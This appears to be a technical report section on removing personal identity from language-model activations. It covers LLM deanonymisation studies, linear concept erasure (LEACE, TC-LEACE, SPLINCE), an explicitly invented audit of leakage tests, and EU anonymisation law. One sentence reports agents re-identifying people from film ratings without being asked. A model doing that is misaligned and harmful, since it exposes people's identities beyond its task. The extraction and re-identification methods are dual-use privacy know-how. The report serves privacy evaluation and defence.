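The total is almost 36 bits. A final figure well below one means the description probably fits nobody but Ann. Erasing her gender perfectly would remove one bit, and the remaining 35 or so would still be enough to identify her. The bits can be added here only because each share is calculated among the people who fit the earlier facts. If the employer had only one office, anyone who knew the employer's name could also work out the town, so learning the town would add no bits.

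The best-known real example is Latanya Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of the US population (cited in Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*). This is plausible because singling out one person among 300 million takes only 28 bits, and the three attributes together supply up to about 31. The 40,000 or so ZIP codes supply up to 15 bits, birth date about 15 and gender one. Some people still can't be singled out because ZIP codes differ greatly in population.

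Writing style can supply further bits of identifying information. *I Am No One* (2026), a study of rewriting text to hide its author, describes style by sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. Removing a direction for names is unlikely to remove any of these features.

### Finding people in text without their names

Until recently, linking such clues to a person required either data organised in tables or hours of a skilled investigator's time. Language models can now do it from ordinary text. Lermen and colleagues summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, handles and web addresses. An AI agent with web search correctly identified 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person in 25 cases, at a cost of $1 to $4 per attempt. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide their identities,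 so the agent would probably identify a smaller share of people who are.

Agents also do better than older methods on data that isn't text. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents given very few film ratings per person re-identified 79.2% of people in the Netflix Prize data, compared with 56.0% for a classical matching method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked records to individuals without being asked to identify anyone.

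Wen and Li (2026) test the removal of names most directly in *AgentDoxx*. They generated 822 interviews from public information about real people and removed direct identifiers. In 143 interviews, at least one of 12 model configurations still identified the person. Masking all remaining named entities, such as places and organisations, in these 143 interviews lowered the average success rate only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of them. The remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time span. Redacting passages chosen by a model trained on earlier attacks lowered the average to 35.1%, but changed more of the text.

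Some models can identify a text's author without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 single texts and asked who wrote them. It named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous, unpublished peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, and the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. The result depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of 91 stories by unknown writers, so this attack is a smaller threat to someone who has published little.

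These attackers read text, but the attacker in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings, which are much closer to the activations that an eraser edits. The attacker is a provider that receives prompts through an anonymising service and compares them with older conversations whose authors it knows. The researchers removed usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from a set of conversations with coding agents before computing the embeddings.

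Matching each new conversation to the most similar old ones identified 50–75% of roughly 30 known developers at least once. For a general chatbot with 500 to 1,500 known users, it identified at most about 10%. In both cases, it also mistook 10% of unknown users for known ones. Rewriting the prompts to hide personal details and style made little difference. Developers often return to the same project, which may help explain why they were easier to recognise.

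### What the task reveals and what the activation adds

An eraser can't remove everything correlated with Ann, since that could include the information the activations are meant to provide. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes a way to decide which correlated information counts as leakage. In its main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, which shows up on the X-ray and reveals the patient's treatment history, which the hospital did not intend to share.

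Call the permitted label W (collapsed lung or not) and the private attribute Z (tube or no tube). There are two ways to learn about Z:

- **Imputation** is inference from W alone. Anyone who knows that a patient has a collapsed lung can guess that a tube is likely, without seeing the embedding.
- **Conditional leakage** is what the embedding reveals about Z among patients with the same W. It is absent if P(h′ | Z, W) = P(h′ | W).

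The paper measures both with AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Suppose that 80% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, but only 20% of those without a tube do. An attacker who scores patients by diagnosis alone ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two patients have the same diagnosis with probability 0.32, which adds 0.16, so the AUROC is 0.80. In general, if β is the difference between the two rates, the best AUROC from the permitted label alone is

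1/2 + |β|/2

This is also the limit for an attacker who sees the embedding, provided that there is no conditional leakage. An attack that exceeds it therefore proves that the embedding adds information, but there can be conditional leakage even if no attack exceeds it. Suppose that half of the patients have a collapsed lung, half have a tube, and the two are unrelated. An embedding that is 1 for patients with exactly one of the two, and 0 for everyone else, is statistically independent of the tube, so it would pass the strictest test for nonlinear attackers. Yet anyone who also knows the diagnosis can work out with certainty who has a tube.

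### Why one edit can't meet both standards

LEACE makes the average activation across the whole population the same for patients with and without a tube. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this global linear guardedness. Task-conditional linear guardedness requires the averages to be equal within each diagnosis. If having a tube is associated with the diagnosis, an embedding can't have both properties and still carry a linear signal about the diagnosis.

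To see why, take a linear score that averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, whether or not they have a tube. With the rates above, the score averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for those without. Global guardedness forbids this difference. One way to remove it is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.6:

| Patients | Average score before | Average score after |
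|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.4 |
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung, tube | 0 | −0.6 |
| No collapsed lung, no tube | 0 | 0 |
| All with a tube | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| All without a tube | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The overall averages now match, but within each diagnosis you can tell from the score who has a tube. The score is also less useful for its permitted purpose, detecting a collapsed lung, because treated patients who have one now score much closer to untreated patients who don't.

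The proof uses the same calculation. If a linear score averages g₁ when W = 1 and g₀ when W = 0, regardless of Z, then its averages for the two values of Z differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so either β = 0 or g₁ = g₀. In the second case, the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. The paper proves a similar result for full statistical independence, so a stronger nonlinear eraser wouldn't avoid the conflict.

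LEACE can leave conditional leakage even when W and Z are unrelated. It removes only one direction here, but a tube may shift activations in one direction for patients with a collapsed lung and in a different direction for other patients.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore changes what the eraser targets. The covariance between the activation and Z has two parts:

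Cov(h, Z) = (average covariance within the diagnoses) + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of patients with a collapsed lung, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares with a tube in the two diagnosis groups, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the groups' average activations. The last term comes from the link between the diagnosis and the tube. LEACE makes the whole sum zero. Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE) makes the covariance zero within each diagnosis and leaves the last term alone. It removes at most two directions, using the same whitening steps as LEACE. The hospital needs both labels to fit TC-LEACE but can then apply it to unlabelled images.

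The main test used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others, so diagnosis alone predicts the presence of a tube with an AUROC of 0.886. The researchers trained new linear and MLP attackers on the edited embeddings and used whichever did better on validation data, except in the row for the linear attacker.

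| AUROC | No edit | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting a tube within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and the best attack without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 from the diagnosis alone. A hospital might have concluded that the embeddings revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis, but an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes with an AUROC of 0.771.

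TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost on the permitted task, with almost the same conditional leakage. It would look like the worse eraser if we considered only the first row. The recovered accuracy was of little benefit to recipients who use an MLP, however, and neither method stopped nonlinear attackers.

TC-LEACE's protection against linear attackers also depended on the fitting data. Only about 100 of the images used to fit it showed a tube without a collapsed lung. When the researchers fitted the erasers on the same embeddings they released, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.564 and 0.530 after LEACE.

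A second set of tests used four image models and 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In one pair, for example, smiling was the permitted label and high cheekbones was the private attribute. After LEACE, attackers who knew the permitted label still detected the private attribute with an average AUROC of 0.860 to 0.900, depending on the model. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so TC-LEACE had little accuracy to recover. It clearly helped in the most strongly associated third of pairs, but its benefit across all pairs did not reach the planned threshold for statistical significance. TC-LEACE is therefore mainly useful when the private attribute and the permitted task are closely linked.

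### Protecting the task doesn't remove the conflict

SPLINCE, an earlier variant of LEACE, also tries to preserve the permitted task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, look for the projection P that changes the activations least while meeting two conditions:

P Cov(h, Z) = 0 and P Cov(h, W) = Cov(h, W)

The first condition hides Z from linear classifiers, as LEACE does. The second keeps the activation's covariance with the task label unchanged. The second condition provably makes no difference to a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on its weights, because SPLINCE and LEACE delete the same directions. It can matter when the later layers stay fixed, as in a language model.

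Holstege and colleagues tested this by removing gender stereotypes about professions from the last layer of Llama models while trying to keep factual gender, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". In Llama 3 8B, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0 before the edit, 7.7 after LEACE and 13.4 after SPLINCE. Both edits removed most of the effect of stereotypes. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE raised the factual effect from 15.7 to 24.3, so the model's behaviour changed even though the covariance was kept fixed. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

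SPLINCE is designed to keep a linear task signal, so the incompatibility result implies that it must leave conditional leakage if the task and the private attribute are associated.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured how much information about the private attribute remains after edits that had kept ordinary linear probes below 55% balanced accuracy. They trained a separate linear probe for the attribute within each task class. They also tried training a small network to disentangle the task from the private attribute before applying LEACE. The table gives the balanced accuracy of the within-class probes. The last column shows the balanced accuracy that the task label alone would give, calculated from the sizes of the test groups.

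| Task and private attribute | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE | Disentangling, then LEACE | Task label alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type; background of the photo | 92.9% | 86.2% | 86.1% | 80.4% | 50% |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 99.3% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 88% |
| Tweet mentions a user; dialect | 80.9% | 69.1% | 69.1% | 65.2% | 50% |
| Toxic comment; mention of gender or sexuality | 75.9% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 55.1% | 50% |

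In the biographies of surgeons and nurses, an ordinary linear probe could barely predict gender after LEACE, but someone who also knew the profession could predict it almost perfectly. Disentangling before erasure reduced this kind of leakage in the other three datasets, most for toxic comments, but it often failed to reduce what a nonlinear probe could find.

### From attributes to people

Many patients have chest tubes, and none of these experiments tried to hide which person an activation came from. The mathematics still applies if Z is the answer to "Is this Ann's record?" If the permitted label is more or less common in Ann's records than in other people's, and the activations still carry a linear signal about that label, a linear eraser can't hide Ann both overall and within each value of the label.

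AUROC is a poor guide to whether someone can find Ann, though. Suppose the permitted label is a hospital department, and all of Ann's records come from cardiology, as do 5% of everyone else's. Then β = 0.95 and the label alone gives an AUROC of 0.975. But in a hospital with 20,000 other patients, about 1,000 would share the label, so it supplies only 4.3 bits of information about which patient she is.

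Erasing within groups is also harder when the target is the identity of many people rather than one attribute. With k people and m values of the permitted label, a version of TC-LEACE might have to remove up to m(k − 1) dimensions, compared with k − 1 for LEACE. It would need several examples of each person under each label, but many people's label never changes, so they would have no examples under the other labels.

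### Which standard should count?

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* takes the side that only conditional leakage counts, and relates this position to two established ideas about privacy. Under contextual integrity, whether a flow of information violates privacy depends on its context and purpose. Differential privacy allows conclusions about a person that follow from facts about the population and not from that person's own data. If most patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, the hospital hasn't leaked anything when a doctor infers a collapsed lung from a chest tube. Counting such inferences as leakage would mean spoiling the diagnosis to hide them, as LEACE partly did for linear classifiers.

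The opposing argument is that anything that helps someone find Ann counts as leakage, because she is no better off if a stranger finds her through permitted information. If three services share activations, one may be permitted to reveal her town, another her employer and the third her age. Each could have no conditional leakage, yet anyone who links the three records is left with five candidates in the example at the start of this section. The first standard also depends on who decides what is permitted. If a developer permits everything in a text except the name, almost nothing else can count as leakage, even though the agents tested by Wen and Li could still identify many of the writers.

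The second standard is closer to what people usually mean by anonymity, but an eraser alone can't meet it. If the permitted label applies only to Ann, β is 1. Conditional leakage is then zero because nobody else shares her label, but no edit that preserves the label can hide her. The only remedy is to permit less information. In the earlier example, revealing that Ann is in her thirties, rather than that she is 34, would leave about 50 people at her employer who fit instead of five.

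The first standard is suitable for judging whether an edit removed a particular identifier, as long as the developer states what information was permitted. It is not enough to support a claim that nobody can work out whose activation it is. To claim that, the developer also has to show how many people match the permitted information, including when an attacker combines it with other records.

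## Which leakage tests support a claim of erasure

The four views of removal lead to different claims about an edit, and each claim needs its own tests. An edit can pass the tests for one claim and fail those for another.

The following audit and its results are invented to show how the tests fit together. A developer fine-tunes a 24-layer language model on documents about 500 made-up people. Each person has a name, an employer, a town and a phone number. The area code depends on the town, and the other seven digits are random. Of the 500 people, 450 appear in one document each and 50 appear in twenty. The developer generates another 500 people in the same way and keeps them out of training. The developer assigns people to groups at random.

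When prompted for the number of someone in the training data, the model often retrieves it from its weights. The developer therefore fits LEACE to the seven random digits at layer 12 and applies it to every token. Each digit has ten possible values, so the edit removes up to 7 × 9 = 63 dimensions.

### Stating the claim and the attacker

The developer should write down the claim before testing, because it's tempting to narrow a claim after a test has failed.

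| Claim | What the attacker has | Tests needed | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model no longer writes the numbers | Prompts and replies | Several extraction methods, with rephrased questions | A method finds more numbers of trained people than of held-out people |
| No linear classifier can find the digits | Edited activations | New linear classifiers, tested on new people | Accuracy is higher for trained people than for held-out people |
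| No practical attacker can find the digits | Edited activations and the design of the edit | Linear and nonlinear attackers, at every token that someone could see | Any attacker does better on trained people |
| The numbers are gone from the weights | The whole model | Extraction with the edit switched off, and after further fine-tuning | Either brings back numbers |

The claim about weights is false because the developer can still extract numbers after switching the edit off.

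The claim also has to specify what the attacker may already know. Here the attacker may know the name, employer and town, so working out the area code from the town doesn't count as leakage. The developer assumes that attackers know how the edit works and can apply it to their own data.

### People the model has never seen

An attacker may get a correct answer by guessing. Running the attack on people held out of the training data measures how often this happens, because the model can't have memorised their phone numbers. If an attack gets the area code right for 92% of people in both the training and held-out groups, that accuracy is no evidence that it recovered anything from the training records.

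Seven random digits are nearly impossible to guess. With 20 guesses per person, the expected number of correct guesses among 200 people is 200 × 20 / 10,000,000, or 0.0004, so one correct number is enough to show a leak. Email addresses are easier to guess because many companies build them from a person's name. Suppose an attack finds 120 of 200 addresses that were in the training data and 90 of 200 that were not. Guessing alone accounts for the second rate, so the leak is the difference of 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 25 points.

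The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) recommends a similar comparison. To find out whether an inference about John Smith relies on his record, an assessor can produce the supposedly anonymous data twice, with and without that record. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from knowledge about people in general. Retraining a model once per person would take a lot of computation, so the audit compares two random groups in a single model. This gives the average effect of being in the training data, but not the effect for each individual.

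Hughes and colleagues controlled for what the model already knew by ignoring any personal information that appeared in 50,000 texts it generated before fine-tuning. This removes many names the model already knew, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining matches between the output and the training data are coincidences, since a common name can appear in both by chance. Counting matches with similar court cases kept out of training would have given the rate of such coincidences.

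Before testing the edit, the developer has to confirm that there is personal information to remove. In their mediation study, Lee and colleagues found a clear sign that the models had memorised email addresses, but largely none for phone numbers or patient IDs. An edit tested only on those phone numbers could look successful without removing anything.

### Splitting the data by person

The developer splits both groups of people in the same way, and a tenth of the trained people in each part appear in twenty documents.

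| Purpose | Trained people | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the layer and directions | 50 | 50 |
| Fitting the eraser | 100 | 100 |
| Training and choosing attackers | 150 | 150 |
| Final test | 200 | 200 |

Using different prompts to train and test a classifier isn't enough to make the test valid. Suppose the developer trains a classifier on ten prompts about Ann, labelled with her phone number, and tests it on ten others. The classifier can learn to recognise Ann's name in the activations and repeat the number from its own labels, so it would score well even if the model had never seen her number. Accuracy would also be high for the held-out people, which would reveal the mistake. The test would then be invalid and would show nothing about the edit.

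If the final test includes only people who were not in the classifier's training data, the classifier has to recover their digits from the activations. It also matters that the eraser is fitted on separate people, because the edit may protect those people better than everyone else.

Some researchers already keep the people in their training data separate from those in their test data. Lee and colleagues trained their SAEs on 50,000 notes that shared no people with either the fine-tuning or the test data. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in breaking voice anonymisation, with 921 speakers for training attackers, 40 others for development and another 40 for the final evaluation. When comparing two voices, an attacker could not use any other recordings from the evaluation set.

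The developer can use each group of people for only one final test. If the developer adjusts the edit after seeing the results and retests it on the same 200 people, the edit may now suit those people in particular. The next test needs new people who are also in the training data, so it is best to create extra people before training.

### Retraining attackers on the edited activations

The developer freezes the edit and trains three new attackers to predict each of the seven digits from the activations at layer 12. A random guess at each digit is right 10% of the time.

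| Attacker | Trained people, before the edit | Trained people, after the edit | Held-out people, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 47% | 11% | 10% |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 50% | 24% | 9% |
| Most similar examples | 38% | 13% | 10% |

The results before the edit show that the attackers can find the digits when the activations contain them. If all three had scored 10% on the original activations, their failure on the edited ones would not be evidence that the edit erased the digits.

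The linear classifier's 11% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing, because with 200 people and seven digits each, chance alone often moves the figure by one or two points. The result is therefore consistent with the claim that linear classifiers cannot find the digits. The multi-layer perceptron's 24% refutes the stronger claim that no practical attacker can find them.

An average digit accuracy of 24% doesn't show how many people's full numbers the attacker can recover. If the attacker had a 24% chance on every digit, independently, it would get a whole number right about once in 22,000 attempts. But the average would also be about 24% if the attacker could read every digit for 31 people and had to guess for the other 169. The developer should therefore count the people whose full number the attacker recovers, and check whether the attacker's confidence reveals which numbers are correct.

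### Other layers, other tokens

Later layers may retrieve the number from the weights again, so the developer repeats the attacks at ten token positions in each of the 12 later layers. If an attacker scored 10% at layer 12 and 30% at layer 18, that would refute a claim about the model's activations in general, but not a narrower claim about a system that shares only the activations from layer 12.

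Testing three attackers on each of the 120 combinations of layer and token makes 360 tests. Even if none of the activations contained the digits, about 18 of these tests would look like leaks at the usual 5% significance level. To avoid these false alarms, the developer uses the 150 people set aside for attackers to find the strongest combination of attacker, layer and token, then tests that combination once on the final 200 people.

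Numbers that users type into a prompt need a separate test. Even a held-out person's number is present in the activations if the prompt contains it, so comparing trained with held-out people cannot measure this kind of leakage. The developer puts random numbers into otherwise identical prompts and tests whether new attackers can tell from the activations which number each prompt contained.

### Extracting numbers in several ways

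Next, the developer tries to make the edited model write the numbers, allowing each method 20 candidate answers per person. The developer finds the optimised prompts by searching against the edited model, using only the people set aside for attackers.

| Method | Correct numbers, 200 trained people | Correct numbers, 200 held-out people |
|---|---|---|
| Four questions containing the person's name | 0 | 0 |
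| The same questions in 30 other wordings | 2 | 0 |
| The text before the number in the training documents | 5 | 0 |
| Prompts optimised against the edited model | 4 | 0 |
| At least one method | 6 | 0 |

Before the edit, at least one method worked for 88 of the 200 trained people, so the edit prevented most of the leaks. But the claim that the model no longer writes the numbers is false, because it still writes six people's numbers. The last row matters most because a person is exposed if any method works. A developer who used only the four questions would have reported complete success.

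### What zero leaks can show

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a leak and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Any higher value would make a clean result even less likely. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The strongest steering in *PrivacyScalpel* left no leaks in 13,200 prompts, which gives an upper bound of 0.023% on the leak rate if the prompts are independent. But they are not independent, because they use four templates for each of 3,300 names, and if the model has memorised someone's address, several of the four prompts are likely to reveal it. Counting people instead of prompts raises the bound to 3/3,300, or 0.09%. Among a million similar people, up to about 900 could have an address that one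 of the four templates reveals.

The result is much weaker evidence about any particular person. Four failed prompts about Ann give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%, on the chance that another prompt of the same kind reveals her address. Lowering that bound would require many more prompts about Ann.

In the audit, finding no leaks among 200 people would put an upper bound of 1.5% on the leak rate. A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 people in the final test with no leaks, so an audit with 500 trained people can't show that leaks are that rare. Any leaks raise the bound, to about 4.7/n for one leak in n people and about 6% for the six leaks in 200.

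Each of these bounds holds only for attacks like the ones tested. The four questions found no phone numbers, which gave an upper bound of 1.5%, but the other methods exposed the numbers of 3% of the same people. The bounds also apply only to people whose data resemble the test data. Real phone numbers may appear in signatures, forwarded emails or spreadsheets, and the model may memorise some of these more easily than others.

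### The worst-affected people

In the audit, numbers leaked for six of the 200 people in the final test, or 3%. All six were among the 20 people who appear in twenty training documents, so the leakage rate was 30% for that group and zero for the other 180. The overall rate therefore greatly understates the risk to people whose details appear often in the training data.

Tomashenko and colleagues' results show a similar gap. On the original recordings in their evaluation set, a speaker recognition system had an equal error rate of 8.76% for women and 0.42% for men, so men were far easier to recognise than the average of 4.59% suggests. For one of the anonymisation systems, the rates on the development data were 28.43% for women and 22.04% for men, so the average of about 25% overstates the protection that men received.

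If a developer tests 200 people with ten prompts each, the person with the most leaks was probably both poorly protected and unlucky, so their measured leak rate is probably too high. The developer should identify the worst-affected people with one set of prompts and measure their leakage with another. A useful report would give the number of people with any leak, the rates for groups that might differ, and the retested rates for the worst-affected people.

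### Planted secrets and exposure

The invented people are a form of canary, a made-up secret that a developer plants in training data to see whether the model memorises it. Canaries help because the developer knows the right answers, can choose how often each secret appears and can keep comparable secrets out of training. They also avoid putting real people at risk. Their main weakness is that a model may memorise them more or less easily than real records. The developer also has to plant them before training. If the model already exists, the developer can use canaries to test how well the edit works on newly added data, but the original data may behave differently.

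An extraction test records only whether the attacker got the number. Exposure, the rank-based measure used to evaluate DEPN, also shows how close the attacker came. With ten million possible numbers, exposure ranges from 0 for the least likely number to 23.3 for the most likely.

The held-out numbers make exposure easier to interpret. They are random, so their ranks should be random too, and the chance that one has an exposure of at least k is 2^(−k). Their average exposure should be about 1.44, close to the 1.58 that Wu and colleagues found for a BERT model that had never seen the Enron emails.

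Suppose that after the edit, the number of one person in the training data never appears in any extraction test but has an exposure of 15. It ranks about 305th out of ten million possible numbers, so an attacker who could check a few hundred numbers would find it. The chance that any of the 200 held-out numbers would score this high is about 0.6%, so the score is strong evidence of a leak that the extraction tests missed.

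Unusually low exposure can also leak information. If the real numbers cluster at the bottom of the ranking, an attacker can search there, as Hu and colleagues did with "forgotten" postcodes. The trained numbers should have the same distribution of ranks as the held-out ones, because a low average exposure could hide ranks that are unusually high or low.

### Was this record in the training data?

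In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to decide whether it was in the training data. The developer gives the attacker the complete records of the 200 people in the training data and the 200 held-out people, in random order. A simple attack measures how well the edited model predicts each record, then labels the most predictable ones as training data.

An attack's average result can understate the risk to some people. Suppose the attacker ranks a random training record above a random held-out one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when it labels only the most predictable records as training data, it picks 24 training records and two held-out ones, so it is right about 24 of 26 people (92%). Developers should therefore report how many people in the training data an attacker can identify with very few false alarms.

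This result would refute the claim that the edited model reveals nothing about its training records. It wouldn't show that anyone can extract a phone number, because the attacker already had the number. Membership can still be sensitive. If the training data came from a clinic, for example, membership reveals that someone was a patient.

The comparison is fair only if the two groups of records differ only in whether the model was trained on them. If all the held-out records were from a later year, an attacker could tell the groups apart by date, and the developer would mistake this for leakage.

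### A broken model should not pass

An edit can stop a model from leaking phone numbers by leaving it able to write only nonsense. The developer therefore has to measure what else the edit changed, and compare the edit with others of the same size along other directions.

Patil and colleagues measured damage in two ways when they tried to delete facts from a model. They tested its accuracy on randomly chosen facts and on neighbouring facts, which had the same relation and the same answer as the deleted one. They describe the goal as minimising

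attack success + λ × damage

where λ reflects how much the damage matters. They reported the two measurements separately because the right λ depends on the application.

General tests can catch serious damage, as they did for two of the SAE edits that Lee and colleagues tried, but they rarely require the model to write a phone number. The developer in the audit therefore also asks the edited model to copy a number from a letter, give a shop's published number and name the employers of people in the training data. If its success at copying falls from 98% to 31% while the other results hardly change, the edit has damaged the model's ability to handle digits in prompts, which refutes a claim that it removed only private numbers. The damage also weakens the evidence from extraction, because a model that struggles to write any phone number will leak fewer of them.

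Some of this damage may be unavoidable. If the claim of erasure covers numbers that users type in, it is true only if the activations after layer 12 contain no information about the digits of those numbers. In that case, the later layers can't copy the digits unless they receive them by another route.

### The legal yardstick

Under the GDPR, data protection rules do not apply to anonymous information. The main official guidance on when an AI model qualifies is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the board issued after the Irish regulator asked whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The board's answer was that regulators must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

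- The likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person directly from the model must be insignificant.
- The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, deliberately or by accident, must be insignificant too.

Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, and regulators have to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The board does not give a percentage for "insignificant". The six leaks in the audit would be hard to defend under any reading of that word, because they came from simple attacks and the people affected were easy to identify.

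The board also expects regulators to consider direct access to the model. It notes that measures applied to a model's outputs may make leaks through queries less likely without reducing the risk of direct extraction. The same reasoning applies to an activation edit if outsiders can obtain the weights. Regulators may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one.

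The board lists attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction as attacks to test against. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance only to those attacks. Developers should document who ran the tests, when, how and with what results. If they can't show that their measures work, a regulator may find they have breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

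Regulators have used three criteria for data in general since 2014: whether someone can single out a person, link records about the same person, or infer information about them. The table's wording follows the 2026 draft guidelines, which refine these criteria. The last column shows the relevant parts of an audit.

| Criterion | Requirement | Relevant tests |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No unique combination of attributes relates to one person | Counting how many people share the attributes that attackers can recover from an activation |
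| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record to other data about the same person | Matching edited activations to texts, recordings or activations from known people |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about a person from the data | New classifiers, extraction, exposure and membership inference, all compared with held-out people |

Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis but may still be anonymous. The EDPB noted in its 2024 opinion that models usually don't contain records that anyone could isolate or link, so inference is the main concern for weights. Records in a database of activations are easier to isolate or link, because each activation contains thousands of numbers and will probably be unique, even after an edit.

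The draft supports reporting the worst case, because a dataset is anonymous only if the protection works for everyone in it, and an attack can succeed by identifying a single person. But a correct guess is not enough if the attacker cannot tell that it is correct. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone infers the salaries of all employees in a large organisation and gets one right with confidence but cannot tell which, which does not violate the No Inference criterion. An attacker with 20 candidate phone numbers is in a stronger position, because calling them may reveal which is correct.

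Whether data are anonymous also depends on who holds them. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in *EDPS v SRB*, and the draft follows it. Edited activations might be anonymous for a research partner but personal data for the company that still has the originals. If the partner could pass them to someone able to identify the people, they may be personal data for the partner too. A developer therefore has to define an attacker for each recipient. The EDPB warns against excluding attackers just because they seem to lack a motive, and it does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. It also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, partly because AI agents are making identification easier.

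Passing these tests doesn't show whether a developer has complied with a request to delete someone's data. The draft covers anonymisation whether or not the original data still exist, and it doesn't address laws that may require deleting them.

The rules may change. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The European Commission also proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that they had kept the existing definition and that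 the European Parliament had not yet settled its position. Negotiations between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had done so, so the proposal had not changed the legal test.
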